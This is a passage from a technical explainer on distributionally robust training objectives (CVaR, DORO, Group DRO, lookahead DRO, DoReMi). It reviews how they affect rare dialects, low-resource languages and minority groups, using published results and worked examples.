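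The flipped labels are better evidence than the removed examples, because the researchers knew which labels were wrong. The 1,000 removed examples were a fifth of the data, and nobody checked whether they were errors. Even the best models in the study made wrong predictions for three in ten defendants, so many of the removed examples may have been correct records of people whose behaviour the available features couldn't predict. Such examples harm a tail objective as much as wrong labels do, because training can't lower their loss in a way that carries over to new cases.

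### Dropping the worst cases before taking the tail

DORO, which stands for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, first discards the share ε of examples with the highest loss and then applies a tail objective to the rest. With losses sorted from highest to lowest, and whole numbers throughout, the CVaR version is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\varepsilon)n}\sum_{i=\varepsilon n+1}^{\varepsilon n+\alpha(1-\varepsilon)n}\ell_{(i)} .$$

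During training, the program does this separately for each batch. For a batch of 400 images with ε = 0.005 and α = 0.2, it computes all 400 losses, ignores the two highest, and takes a gradient step on the next 80 or so. The ignored examples stay in the dataset, and each can contribute to a later step if its loss falls relative to the others.

In the earlier example of the hundred prompts, suppose the ten hard common prompts are garbled text and α and ε are both 0.1. DORO discards the ten prompts with the highest loss and trains on the worst nine of the remaining 90.

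| Dialect loss | Garbled loss | CVaR trains on | DORO trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | garbled prompts | dialect prompts |
| 4 | 3 | dialect prompts | garbled prompts |

DORO therefore helps a group whose loss is high but still below that of the noise. If the model serves the group so badly that the group's loss exceeds that of the noise, DORO discards the prompts that CVaR would have trained on. It will discard them again at the next step unless training on other text happens to lower their loss.

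Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on two larger datasets. For CivilComments, they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on 269,038 online comments to recognise toxic ones. In CelebA, an image network has to recognise blond hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities. Each dataset has 16 overlapping groups, made by pairing each of eight attributes with each of the two possible labels. Examples of attributes are a religion that the comment mentions and the sex of the person in the photograph. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 95% confidence intervals.

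| Dataset | Objective | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Average training | 92.0 ± 0.2 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CivilComments | CVaR | 89.1 ± 0.8 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CivilComments | CVaR-DORO | 90.5 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
| CelebA | Average training | 95.0 ± 0.4 | 53.9 ± 2.0 |
| CelebA | CVaR | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 |
| CelebA | CVaR-DORO | 92.9 ± 0.5 | 72.2 ± 3.1 |

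On the language task, plain CVaR lowered average accuracy by about three points and had no measurable effect on worst-group accuracy. CVaR-DORO raised worst-group accuracy by 3.4 points over training on the average loss, only just more than the combined margin of error of about 3.2 points over five runs. The image results are much clearer. CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points but lowered average accuracy by almost as much, while CVaR-DORO achieved a larger gain and lowered average accuracy by only two points. The chi-square version of DORO was less impressive. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 68.3%, compared with 67.8% for ordinary chi-square DRO, a difference well within the margin of error.

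The researchers used group labels, which a developer in this situation doesn't have, to choose the best α, ε and training checkpoint for each method. The choice of checkpoint matters because accuracy still fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across passes was 8.6 points for average training, 21.5 for CVaR and 16.8 for CVaR-DORO, so stopping a pass earlier or later could wipe out the gain.

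### When the dropped share is larger than the group

The smallest group in CelebA is blond men, with 1,387 photographs, or 0.85% of the training set. The best setting for CVaR-DORO dropped 0.5% of each batch, which is more than half the size of that group. In CivilComments the smallest group is toxic comments that mention one of the less common religions, at 0.37% of the data, and the best setting was 1%. In a batch of 128 this rounds down to one comment, or 0.78%, which is twice the group's share, so the whole group could have been dropped from training.

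That evidently didn't happen on a large scale to the worst-served groups, since DORO improved their accuracy. But we can't tell from the accuracies which examples the program dropped. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose with ε, peaked at 0.005 and then fell. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. The decline beyond that point would also be consistent with a larger ε starting to remove blond men.

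The guarantee for DORO offers little reassurance at these sizes. Let α be the share of the smallest group and σ a bound on the root mean square of the loss on clean data. Zhai and colleagues prove that, if ε is at least the true share of outliers, the worst group's mean loss is at most the larger of

$$3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}\quad\text{and}\quad \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}} .$$

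Even without the proof, a group with share α can't have a mean loss above $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, because its members would otherwise push the root mean square loss of the whole dataset above σ. The second term is smaller than this limit only if ε is less than about α/9. For blond men, ε would have to be below 0.1%, less than a fifth of the value that worked best. The proof therefore adds a guarantee only for groups at least about nine times as large as the share of data that DORO discards.

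The best tail share, α, was also much larger than the theory allows. The coverage guarantee for CVaR requires α to be no larger than the smallest group's share, which is 0.0085 on CelebA. In the main comparison, the best values were 0.1 for CVaR and 0.2 for CVaR-DORO, about 12 and 23 times as large. This is probably because a tail of 0.85% contains only three or four images in a batch of 400, so a few mislabelled ones can fill it. A wider tail dilutes the noise and still gives hard groups extra weight. But then the guarantee doesn't explain the benefit, and the developer has to find α by trial.

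Some of the difficulty is unavoidable, as Zhai and colleagues show with a case involving two candidate models. As a numerical example, suppose Model A has a loss of 10 on 1% of the data and zero on the rest, while Model B has a loss of 1 on everything. With α = 0.05, Model A's CVaR is 10 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 2 and Model B's is 1. Model B is the better choice if the 1% are real users, but if they are garbage, Model A is perfect on all the data that matter. The training set is the same either way, so no algorithm that uses only the training set can choose correctly in both situations. DORO therefore resolves the question that Hashimoto and colleagues left open only up to this limit. To get beyond it, a developer needs other evidence of which unusual examples are genuine.

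### Rare dialect and web filters

Language-model developers drop suspicious text long before training with any tail objective begins. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects African American English, which they call African American Language. They ran a dialect classifier on 12 collections of pretraining text. It assigned 0.18% of documents to the dialect in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages.

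They then applied 16 automatic filters to equal numbers of web texts that the classifier had assigned to African American English and to mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the African American English texts. Some of the filters score a text by its perplexity, the exponential of its loss per token. A filter that keeps low-perplexity text discards high-loss examples much as DORO does, but it removes them permanently.

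A simpler filter has the same effect. C4, a widely used web collection, excludes pages that contain any word from a list of offensive terms. According to *Data Caricatures*, this list removed about 8% of all documents and 37% of those the classifier had labeled as African American English.

But some of the text the filters removed was junk. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check C4 documents that the classifier had flagged. The annotators found features of the dialect in only 23% of the documents where the classifier was most confident (a probability of at least 0.9). Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts that did have such features were unlikely to come from a native speaker, and most of those looked machine-written.

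Removing these texts therefore takes away the little real dialect the web contains, but giving them extra weight because of their high loss would also teach the model a good deal of spam and imitation. Even a dialect classifier, which uses more information than the loss, doesn't reliably separate real dialect from the rest.

### What recent fine-tuning does with high-loss examples

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 treat a high loss mainly as a warning sign. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) modifies DRO so that the weights minimise the loss within the permitted set instead of maximising it, which reduces the influence of probable labelling errors. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) also gives more weight to low-loss examples, but does so to keep a model from losing its earlier abilities while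 it learns a new task.

*ReSURE* (2025), a method for fine-tuning on multi-turn conversations, reduces the weight of samples whose loss is more than one standard deviation above the norm for that turn. It never reduces the weight to zero, and sets the minimum at the 5th percentile of the weights in the batch. A minimum at the 1st percentile penalised valid hard examples too much, while the 10th or 25th let through more noise. *PORT* (2026) gives noisy preference pairs smaller weights. Its derivation shows that this helps when the annotators' labels are noisier than the model's own predictions.

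The most detailed evidence against training on hard examples comes from Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common preference-based fine-tuning method. They measured how hard each pair of answers was by training models on one half of the data and computing the loss on the other half. They then discarded the hardest half of the pairs and trained on the rest, from easy to hard. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate adjusted for answer length rose from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. A CVaR objective with α = 0.5 would concentrate on roughly the half they discarded.

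Gao and colleagues propose that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity, and don't think that they are mostly errors. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of pairs, performance still declined once training reached them. This rules out nearly all the pairs being mislabelled, but not a mixture of good and bad labels, because swapping every pair would also spoil the correct ones. The capacity explanation is supported by the best share of the data to train on, which rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. If that trend continues, training on the tail should do less damage in today's much larger models, but the trend is based on only three model sizes.

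Other results favour keeping hard examples or giving them more weight. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) confirms that DPO does worse on pairs whose two answers have similar scores, but it also cites earlier work in which removing difficult pairs harmed performance on tests of trustworthiness. *DataFlex* (2026) describes a method by Sow and colleagues that gives larger weights to high-loss samples and improves overall performance. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts into bins by difficulty and puts extra weight on the hardest, which may include few or many prompts from rare users.

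There is much less evidence on rare users themselves. Gao and colleagues compared their models on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which measure general quality. A method could do well on all three while discarding most of a small group's preferences. Zhai and colleagues did measure results by group, but they used a classifier with fixed labels and grouped comments by topic, not by author. CVaR fine-tuning of current models often concerns another kind of tail. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, for example, the tail consists of the worst answers that the model samples for one prompt. It is hard to find an experiment that fine-tunes a current chatbot with an example-level tail objective, records whose texts gain or lose weight, and then compares the chatbot's answers for speakers of different dialects.

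## When the tail is made of topics or languages

When an objective ranks single examples, one garbled sentence can enter the tail, but it barely changes the mean loss of a topic with thousands of other sentences. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) therefore let the adversary reweight only whole topics. They call this objective topic CVaR. Later researchers reweighted languages and sources of pretraining text in the same way.

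### Reweighting whole topics

Suppose topic $z$ makes up a share $p_z$ of the training data, and the model's mean loss on it is $L_z(\theta)$. The adversary chooses one weight $q_z$ per topic:

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_z q_z\,L_z(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_z\le \frac{p_z}{\alpha},\quad \sum_z q_z=1.$$

As in ordinary CVaR, no sentence can receive more than 1/α times its original weight, but all the sentences in a topic now gain or lose weight together. If α is no larger than the share of the smallest topic, the adversary can put all its weight on one topic, and the objective becomes the highest mean loss of any topic. Most of the experiments on languages use this special case, called Group DRO.

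Every reweighting of topics is also a permitted reweighting of single sentences, so for the same loss, topic CVaR is never higher than ordinary CVaR. Its bound is tighter but covers only topics and mixtures of topics. In the earlier example, ten of the hundred prompts are in a rare dialect. If the topics are food and sport, each might have five dialect prompts, five hard common prompts and 40 easy ones. Both topics then have a mean loss of 0.9, and every mixture of them is 10% dialect, so no choice of α gives the dialect extra weight. Topics can represent rare subjects, but they do not reliably identify a dialect whose speakers write about the same things as everyone else.

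### Why the loss needs a baseline

Suppose a model's loss on news is 4.4 nats per word when the best possible is 4.3, and its loss on restaurant reviews is 3.8 when the best possible is 3.4. An adversary that compares raw losses puts its weight on news, where the loss can fall by at most 0.1 nats. If it first subtracts the best possible loss from each, it puts its weight on reviews, where the loss can fall by up to 0.4.

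Oren and colleagues define the baselined loss of a sentence $x$ as $\log p(x\mid z)-\log p_\theta(x)$, where $p(x\mid z)$ is the true probability of the sentence within its topic. Its mean over the topic is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the topic's true distribution and the model's, which is zero only if the two match exactly. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss would make no difference in average training, because it doesn't depend on the model's parameters, but in topic CVaR it changes which topics the adversary selects.

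Nobody knows the true probabilities, but the adversary needs only their average for each topic. Oren and colleagues estimate it by training a bigram model on each topic and measuring its mean loss. A bigram model predicts text badly, but if all the estimates are 1 nat too high, all the baselined losses drop by 1 nat and their order stays the same. Uneven errors can change the order. If the estimate is 1 nat too high for news and 1.5 nats too high for reviews, the baselined losses in the example become −0.9 and −1.1, and the adversary selects news again.

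### Finding and training on the worst topics

The topics come from latent Dirichlet allocation, an older statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Oren and colleagues used it to assign each training sentence to the most probable of ten topics.

During training, the program keeps a running average of the baselined loss on each topic, because a single batch may contain only a few sentences from a rare one. It then assigns the adversary's weights greedily, starting with the topic with the highest average. Suppose α = 0.2 and three topics have the following shares and losses.

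| Topic | Share of data | Average loss | Cap (share / α) | Weight | Multiple of original weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| B | 20% | 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 70% | 30 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Topic A gets its full cap, topic B gets what is left, and topic C gets nothing. The program multiplies each sentence's gradient by the number in the last column.

Training was unstable when α was small, so Oren and colleagues made three changes. They never set α below 0.2, kept every topic's weight at or above a tenth of its original value, and gave recent batches more weight in the running averages. The lower limit on α restricts how much the method can help a very small group, because a topic's weight can rise at most fivefold. A topic with Tagalog's 0.010% share of Common Crawl could reach a weight of only 0.05%.

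### Restaurant reviews in a corpus of news

To test the method, Oren and colleagues mixed 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews with increasing amounts of newswire text and measured perplexity on new reviews. A model trained only on reviews reached a perplexity of 32. When news made up 90% of the data, average training gave a perplexity of 43, although the number of reviews was the same. Topic CVaR lowered this by 5.5 points, half of the increase. It did almost as well as a version that used the true source of each sentence instead of automatic topics. On hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which were not in the training data, it lowered perplexity by 4 points.

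Training on average loss gave better results on reviews when news made up 30% of the data than when there was no news, and perplexity rose sharply only once reviews fell below 40%.

The method needed both topics and the baseline. Without topics, perplexity exceeded 80 for every mixture at α = 0.2, because the tail could consist entirely of disfluent sentences. Training focused almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict, when the baseline was removed.

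Some of the gain may be specific to isolated sentences. A model that processes one sentence at a time has no context at the first word to indicate whether the sentence comes from a review or a news story. If it assigns reviews a probability of 10%, this uncertainty can add as much as ln 10 = 2.3 nats to the loss on a review sentence. With α = 0.2, topic CVaR can raise the weight of reviews to 50%, which lowers that maximum to ln 2 = 0.7 nats. For a 15-word sentence, the reduction is about 0.11 nats per word, while the whole improvement in perplexity from 43 to 37.5 is 0.14 nats per word. A chatbot's prompt usually reveals the topic, so a chatbot would gain less from this effect.

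The improvement also favoured typical reviews. Topic CVaR gave higher probabilities to stock remarks about generous portions and friendly staff, while average training did better on reviews that mentioned an accident or an address. The objective averages over the texts in each topic, so it does not protect unusual texts within a topic.

### Thirty-nine languages in one model

The usual way to help languages with little text is temperature sampling, which draws language $i$ with a probability proportional to $|D_i|^{1/\tau}$, where $|D_i|$ is the amount of text in that language. A temperature τ of 1 gives average training, and a very high τ samples all languages almost equally often. With an exponent 1/τ of 0.3, a common choice, a language with 55 times as much text as another is sampled only 3.3 times as often. The formula depends only on the amount of text, not on how well the model performs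 in each language.

In *Balancing Average and Worst-Case Accuracy in Multitask Learning*, Michel, Ruder and Yogatama (2021) compared temperature sampling with DRO on 39 languages. English had 55 times as much text as Yoruba, which had the least. The researchers also trained a separate model on each language, to use as a baseline in one version of DRO and to measure results. The gap in the table is how much higher the multilingual model's perplexity is than the single-language model's.

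| Method | Average perplexity | Worst perplexity | Average gap | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling (exponent 1) | 48.7 | 135.5 | 358.3% | 1170.7% |
| Temperature sampling (exponent 0.3) | 24.0 | 41.2 | 130.6% | 213.7% |
| Equal sampling (exponent 0) | 23.9 | 48.7 | 128.2% | 198.1% |
| Group DRO | 24.5 | 35.1 | 142.7% | 286.7% |
| Group DRO with baselined loss | 23.9 | 50.7 | 127.3% | 168.5% |
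| Lookahead DRO | 23.6 | 55.5 | 126.0% | 191.7% |

Group DRO had the lowest worst-language perplexity, 35.1, compared with 41.2 for the best sampling rule. But it did this by concentrating on languages that are hard to predict and giving too little weight to easier ones that the model could have learned much better. Its worst gap was 286.7%, compared with 198.1% for equal sampling. Baselining cut the worst gap to 168.5%. These three gaps correspond to baselined losses of 1.35, 1.09 and 0.99 nats per token.

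The two measures therefore disagree about which method protects the worst-served language. The gap is the better guide, since raw perplexity partly reflects the language and the tokeniser. But the gap's baseline is a single-language model, and one trained on only a small amount of Yoruba is a poor model of Yoruba. Chang and colleagues found that adding text in similar languages could help a low-resource language as much as adding 33% more text in that language. The lowest achievable loss is therefore below the baseline's, so the gap understates how much the model could improve, probably most for rare languages.

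The comparison may also understate what the tail objectives can do, because Michel and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by its average loss over all languages.

### Looking one step ahead

Michel and colleagues designed lookahead DRO to correct two faults in group DRO. First, if a hard language still has the highest loss after the model has learned all it can, group DRO can keep training on that language while others stop improving. Second, group DRO doesn't account for transfer, the effect that training on one language has on another. If two languages interfere with each other, the highest loss and the training weight can then alternate between them.

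Lookahead DRO chooses weights according to what the losses will be after the next training step. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss $\ell_i$ on language $i$. A small step of size λ on language $j$ changes the loss on language $i$ to approximately

$$L_{ij}=\ell_i-\lambda\,g_i^{\top}g_j .$$

A positive dot product means that training on $j$ helps $i$. The method then looks for the training weights $w$ that make the highest of the new losses as low as possible:

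$$\min_{w}\ \max_i\ \sum_j L_{ij}\,w_j .$$

If several sets of weights do equally well, the method uses the most even one. For example, if the worst language has converged, its gradient is zero and no choice of weights can change its loss, so the method spreads the weights evenly and the other languages can keep improving. It does the same if all the gradients are identical. If the gradients are at right angles, so that no language affects another, it trains on the worst language exactly as Group DRO does.

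In practice, small errors in the gradients made the best weights jump around. Michel and colleagues instead adjust the weights gradually, recompute the dot products only every 100 or 1,000 steps, and scale the gradient of each language they might train on to length 1. After this scaling, a step along a language's own gradient lowers its loss at least as much as a step along any other. So if one language is clearly the worst and can still improve, the exact solution would be to train on it alone. The method can differ from Group DRO only because the weights change gradually, because the worst language has converged, or because other languages have losses nearly as high.

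Lookahead DRO had the best averages of all the multilingual models, but its worst-language perplexity of 55.5 was higher than that of every method except proportional sampling. Its worst gap was only slightly smaller than that of equal sampling (191.7% compared with 198.1%), and the results have no margins of error. These figures do not show a clear benefit for the worst-served language, although lookahead needs less compute than baselining, which required 39 extra models. In a separate experiment on image classification, the differences between methods shrank as the model grew, so lookahead may matter mainly when model capacity is limited.

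### When a baseline is unavailable

Estimating the lowest achievable value is impractical for some losses. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in multilingual speech recognition. The training loss tends to grow with the length of the recording. Spanish had many long recordings and so a high loss, and Group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the languages the system recognised best.

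They dealt with length by using batches with roughly equal amounts of audio, and they softened the adversary. Its objective becomes

$$\max_q\ \sum_g \log(q_g+s)\,L_g ,$$

where $s$ is a smoothing constant. The logarithm makes each further increase in a group's weight worth less, so the adversary no longer puts everything on one group. At the optimum, $q_g+s$ is proportional to the group's loss, provided that no weight reaches zero. For losses of 3, 2 and 1 with $s=0.1$, the weights are 55%, 33% and 12%, while Group DRO would put 100% on the first group.

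Bartelds and colleagues tested five sets of languages. The error rate for the worst language fell in all five, by up to 47.1%, and the average error fell by up to 32.9%. The smoothing limits the damage from a misleading loss but doesn't remove it, because a language with a high unavoidable loss still gets more weight than it should.

### Translation and the smallest language

In *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), Zhou, Levy and colleagues object that Group DRO counts only the language with the highest loss. Suppose one model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 on three language pairs, and another has a loss of 1 on each. Group DRO ranks the second model as better, though most people would choose the first. With equal starting weights and a budget of ρ = 0.1, chi-square DRO over language pairs gives a loss of 0.64 for the first model and 1 for the second, so it ranks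 the first as better.

After each pass through the data, Zhou and colleagues compute new weights and draw the sentences for the next pass in those proportions. They do this instead of multiplying gradients by the weights because that would change the size of the training steps, and translation models are sensitive to step size.

The table gives results for translation between English and four languages. Turkish had the least training data, at 3.9% of the total. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

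| Method | Into English, average | Into English, from Turkish | From English, average | From English, into Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 23.99 | 19.85 | 19.87 | 13.29 |
| Temperature sampling, τ = 5 | 24.76 | 21.89 | 20.29 | 16.09 |
| Near-equal sampling, τ = 100 | 24.43 | 22.44 | 20.13 | 16.44 |
| Group DRO | 23.38 | 21.89 | 19.01 | 15.52 |
| CVaR over languages, with resampling | 24.52 | 20.98 | 19.82 | 14.82 |
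| Chi-square DRO, with resampling | 25.06 | 22.33 | 20.72 | 15.53 |

Chi-square DRO had the best average score in both translation directions, and for Turkish it beat training on the average loss by more than 2 points. But near-equal sampling, which needs no adversary, did even better for Turkish, by 0.9 points when translating from English. Neither Group DRO nor CVaR beat temperature sampling with τ = 5 on average. The batch method of Levy and colleagues did worst, averaging 20.24 when translating into English.

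DRO's adversary gives more weight to languages with high loss, which need not be the small ones. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues tracked these weights while training on transcripts of TED talks. Small languages gained weight at the start, but Hindi soon reached a low loss despite having little data, and it lost its extra weight. Korean had plenty of data but kept a high weight throughout, because it differs so much from English that its loss stayed high.

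The choice of baseline mattered here too, because a single-language baseline can make a rare language's need for improvement look too small, and an overfitted one can make it look too large. Zhou and colleagues subtracted the loss of a model they had already trained by ordinary means. When they trained that model with near-equal sampling on the TED data, it saw the few thousand sentences of the smallest languages so often that it fitted them perfectly. This made the baseline for these languages unrealistically low, so the adversary gave them too much weight, and the average score for translation from English fell from 22.21 to 21.37.

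### Using DRO to choose pretraining data

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses Group DRO to decide how much text to take from each source when pretraining a model. The method first trains a small reference model on the default mixture of sources. It then trains a second small model with Group DRO, using that model's loss minus the reference model's loss, so a source gains weight when the second model does worse on it than the reference. The developer then discards both models and trains a much larger one in the ordinary way, drawing text from each source in proportion to its average weight during the second model's training.

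Xie and colleagues tested this on the Pile, which has 22 sources, including web pages, scientific papers and subtitles. They used models with 280 million parameters to set the source weights for training a model with 8 billion. The larger model's loss fell on every source, from 1.71 to 1.46 nats per token on the worst one and from 1.64 to 1.40 on average. Its accuracy on question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose by 6.5 points.

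All eight sources that each made up less than 1% of the original mixture gained share, and their combined share rose from 3.9% to 12.6%. Scientific papers from the preprint server arXiv dropped from 10.5% to 0.4%, yet the loss on them also fell. A source can therefore benefit from other text in the mixture even as its own share shrinks. Xie and colleagues suggest that models need fewer examples from very predictable and very unpredictable sources, which leaves more of the mixture for sources in between.

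However, the weights changed with the size of the small models. When these had 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, DoReMi favoured a different collection of web pages, and the large model's worst-source loss was 1.58 instead of 1.46. The billion-parameter model trained with Group DRO was also worse than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 sources. Xie and colleagues suspect this happened because the training multiplied the loss by weights instead of resampling the data, which would agree with the translation results. In these experiments, DRO was more useful for choosing data than for training the final model.

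The groups were also coarse. One general web crawl grew from 11% to 61% of the mixture, but the whole crawl had a single weight, so the method couldn't favour one dialect or community within it.

Later researchers often predict the effects of a mixture instead of using an adversary. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that model how sampling ratios affect loss as models grow, and others that estimate how much each language contributes to the mixture. DRO has also been applied to later stages of training. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses it to adjust the mix of domains on which one model learns from several teacher models, along with robust statistics to limit the influence of outliers.

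### The limits of capacity

In Chang and colleagues' small models, adding a billion tokens in other languages hurt performance in a high-resource language about as much as removing 63% of that language's own text. In the smallest models, it hurt about as much as removing 88%. All of these models were probably too small to learn all of the text.

Larger models show much less competition between languages. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, keeping English at 40% of the data while raising the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When those languages appeared in their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. With temperature sampling, the loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707.

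But the added languages have little text, so they could hardly harm the model's English when sampled in their natural proportions. The loss on English also doesn't show how well the model learned those languages. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the harm that does occur to limited capacity and to noisy text in low-resource languages, which has more effect when languages are sampled more evenly. The same objection applies to any tail objective that gives those languages more weight.

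Extra weight also has diminishing returns, because it usually means repeating the same text. Dag and colleagues use a formula in which the first pass through a language's $U$ unique tokens counts fully and later passes count less and less. After $R$ repetitions, the effective amount of text is

$$U+\frac{U}{r}\left(1-e^{-rR}\right),$$

which never exceeds $U(1+1/r)$. If $r$ were 0.2, for example, twenty passes would be worth about 5.9 times the original text, and no number of passes would be worth more than six.

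Adding capacity can also help. A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of parameters, called experts, but uses only a few for each token, so it can store more without much extra computation. Dag and colleagues expanded training from 12 languages to 200 while keeping the amount of text per language the same. To make languages easier to compare, they measured each one's loss relative to a model that uses only word frequencies. The expansion raised this relative loss on the original 12 languages by 0.080 nats in ordinary models but by only 0.014 in models with 32 experts. These models used at most 590 million parameters per token.

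Experts help most when similar languages share them. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Group then Scale*, continued training a small model on 18 languages and gave each group of similar languages its own expert. Average perplexity was 19.5 with six groups and 21.6 with ordinary training on the same amount of text. For Urdu, one of the three low-resource languages, the figures were 26.8 and 29.8. Random groups lowered the average only to 20.9, so about two thirds of the improvement came from grouping similar languages together.

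Even with 32 experts, some languages can get worse while the average holds steady. In one case, Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200. Restoring the average loss on the original 50 to its earlier level took 1.92 times the original computation, and 32 of the 50 were still worse off than before. Getting all 50 to do at least as well as before took 2.32 times the original computation, about 21% more than restoring the average. Dag and colleagues did not test whether a tail objective could protect every language with less computation.

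## When the tail is a labelled group and the model can fit all its training data

Many fine-tuning sets are small enough for a model to learn every example. If each example carries a group label, training can target a rare group directly. But once the model has learned every example, every group's training loss is near zero, so the objective has very little loss left to reweight, even if the model still performs badly on new cases from one group. This doesn't happen when the groups are whole languages, because a model never predicts a language's text perfectly and some languages always have a higher loss than others.

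### How Group DRO moves weight between groups

Group DRO minimises the highest mean loss of any group. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the mean training loss of group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_{q}\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),\qquad q_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g=1.$$

It has no tail share α, so a group with 50 examples can receive all the weight. Most later work uses the algorithm that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. At each step, it multiplies every group's weight by the exponential of the group's loss and then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1:

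$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta_q L_h}} .$$

Here $\eta_q$ is a step size. The algorithm then updates the model, multiplying each group's gradient by its new weight. If the weights start out equal, a group's weight is proportional to the exponential of $\eta_q$ times the sum of its losses so far. If two groups had constant losses of 1 and 2 nats and $\eta_q=0.01$, the second group would have 73% of the weight after 100 steps and over 99% after 500. In practice, the second group's loss falls as it gains weight, and the weights stop changing once both losses are near zero.

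Sagawa and colleagues found this gradual update more stable than Oren and colleagues' method, which gives the worst topics as much weight as the cap allows. The gradual update adds less than 5% to the training time. For convex losses, they prove that the gap to the best achievable worst-group loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, but this guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks.

For convex losses, some fixed set of weights would produce the same model as Group DRO, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For other losses, suitable fixed weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which the lowest achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimising any fixed weighted average of the two losses gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

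Groups can be defined by both the user and the task. *Not Safe for All* (2026), which examines safety filters for image generators, applies the same update to twelve groups, each made up of either toxic or benign prompts in one variety of English. A filter that blocks too many benign prompts in Jamaican English therefore has a different worst group from one that lets toxic ones through.

### What happened when training ran to the end

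Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on three classification tasks in which a shortcut works for most examples but fails for some groups. In MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in this dataset often contain negation words such as "never" or "nothing", so a model can learn to treat those words as a sign of contradiction. The researchers divided the examples into six groups by answer and by whether they contain a negation word. The smallest group, implications with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

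CelebA has the same kind of shortcut, because few of its blond celebrities are men. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

They fine-tuned BERT for MultiNLI and ResNet-50, an image network, for the other two. In one set of runs, they continued training until the models classified almost every training example correctly. In the others, the researchers either stopped after a few passes through the data or added a strong penalty on large parameters. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

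| Dataset | Training | Average training: average accuracy | Average training: worst group | Group DRO: average accuracy | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | To convergence | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Stopped early | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |
| CelebA | To convergence | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
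| CelebA | Stopped early | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| Waterbirds | To convergence | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

On MultiNLI, Group DRO made almost no difference at convergence. With early stopping, it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. The same pattern was stronger on CelebA.

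In Sagawa and colleagues' results, Group DRO gained 16.9 points on Waterbirds at convergence, even though it and the comparison model both classified every training image correctly. This conflicts with their statement that Group DRO brought no improvement at convergence. A deep network can fit the same data in many ways, and the weights may have influenced which one training reached. The gain is reported without a margin of error, so it is a reason to doubt that the weights never matter at convergence, but not strong evidence of how much they help.

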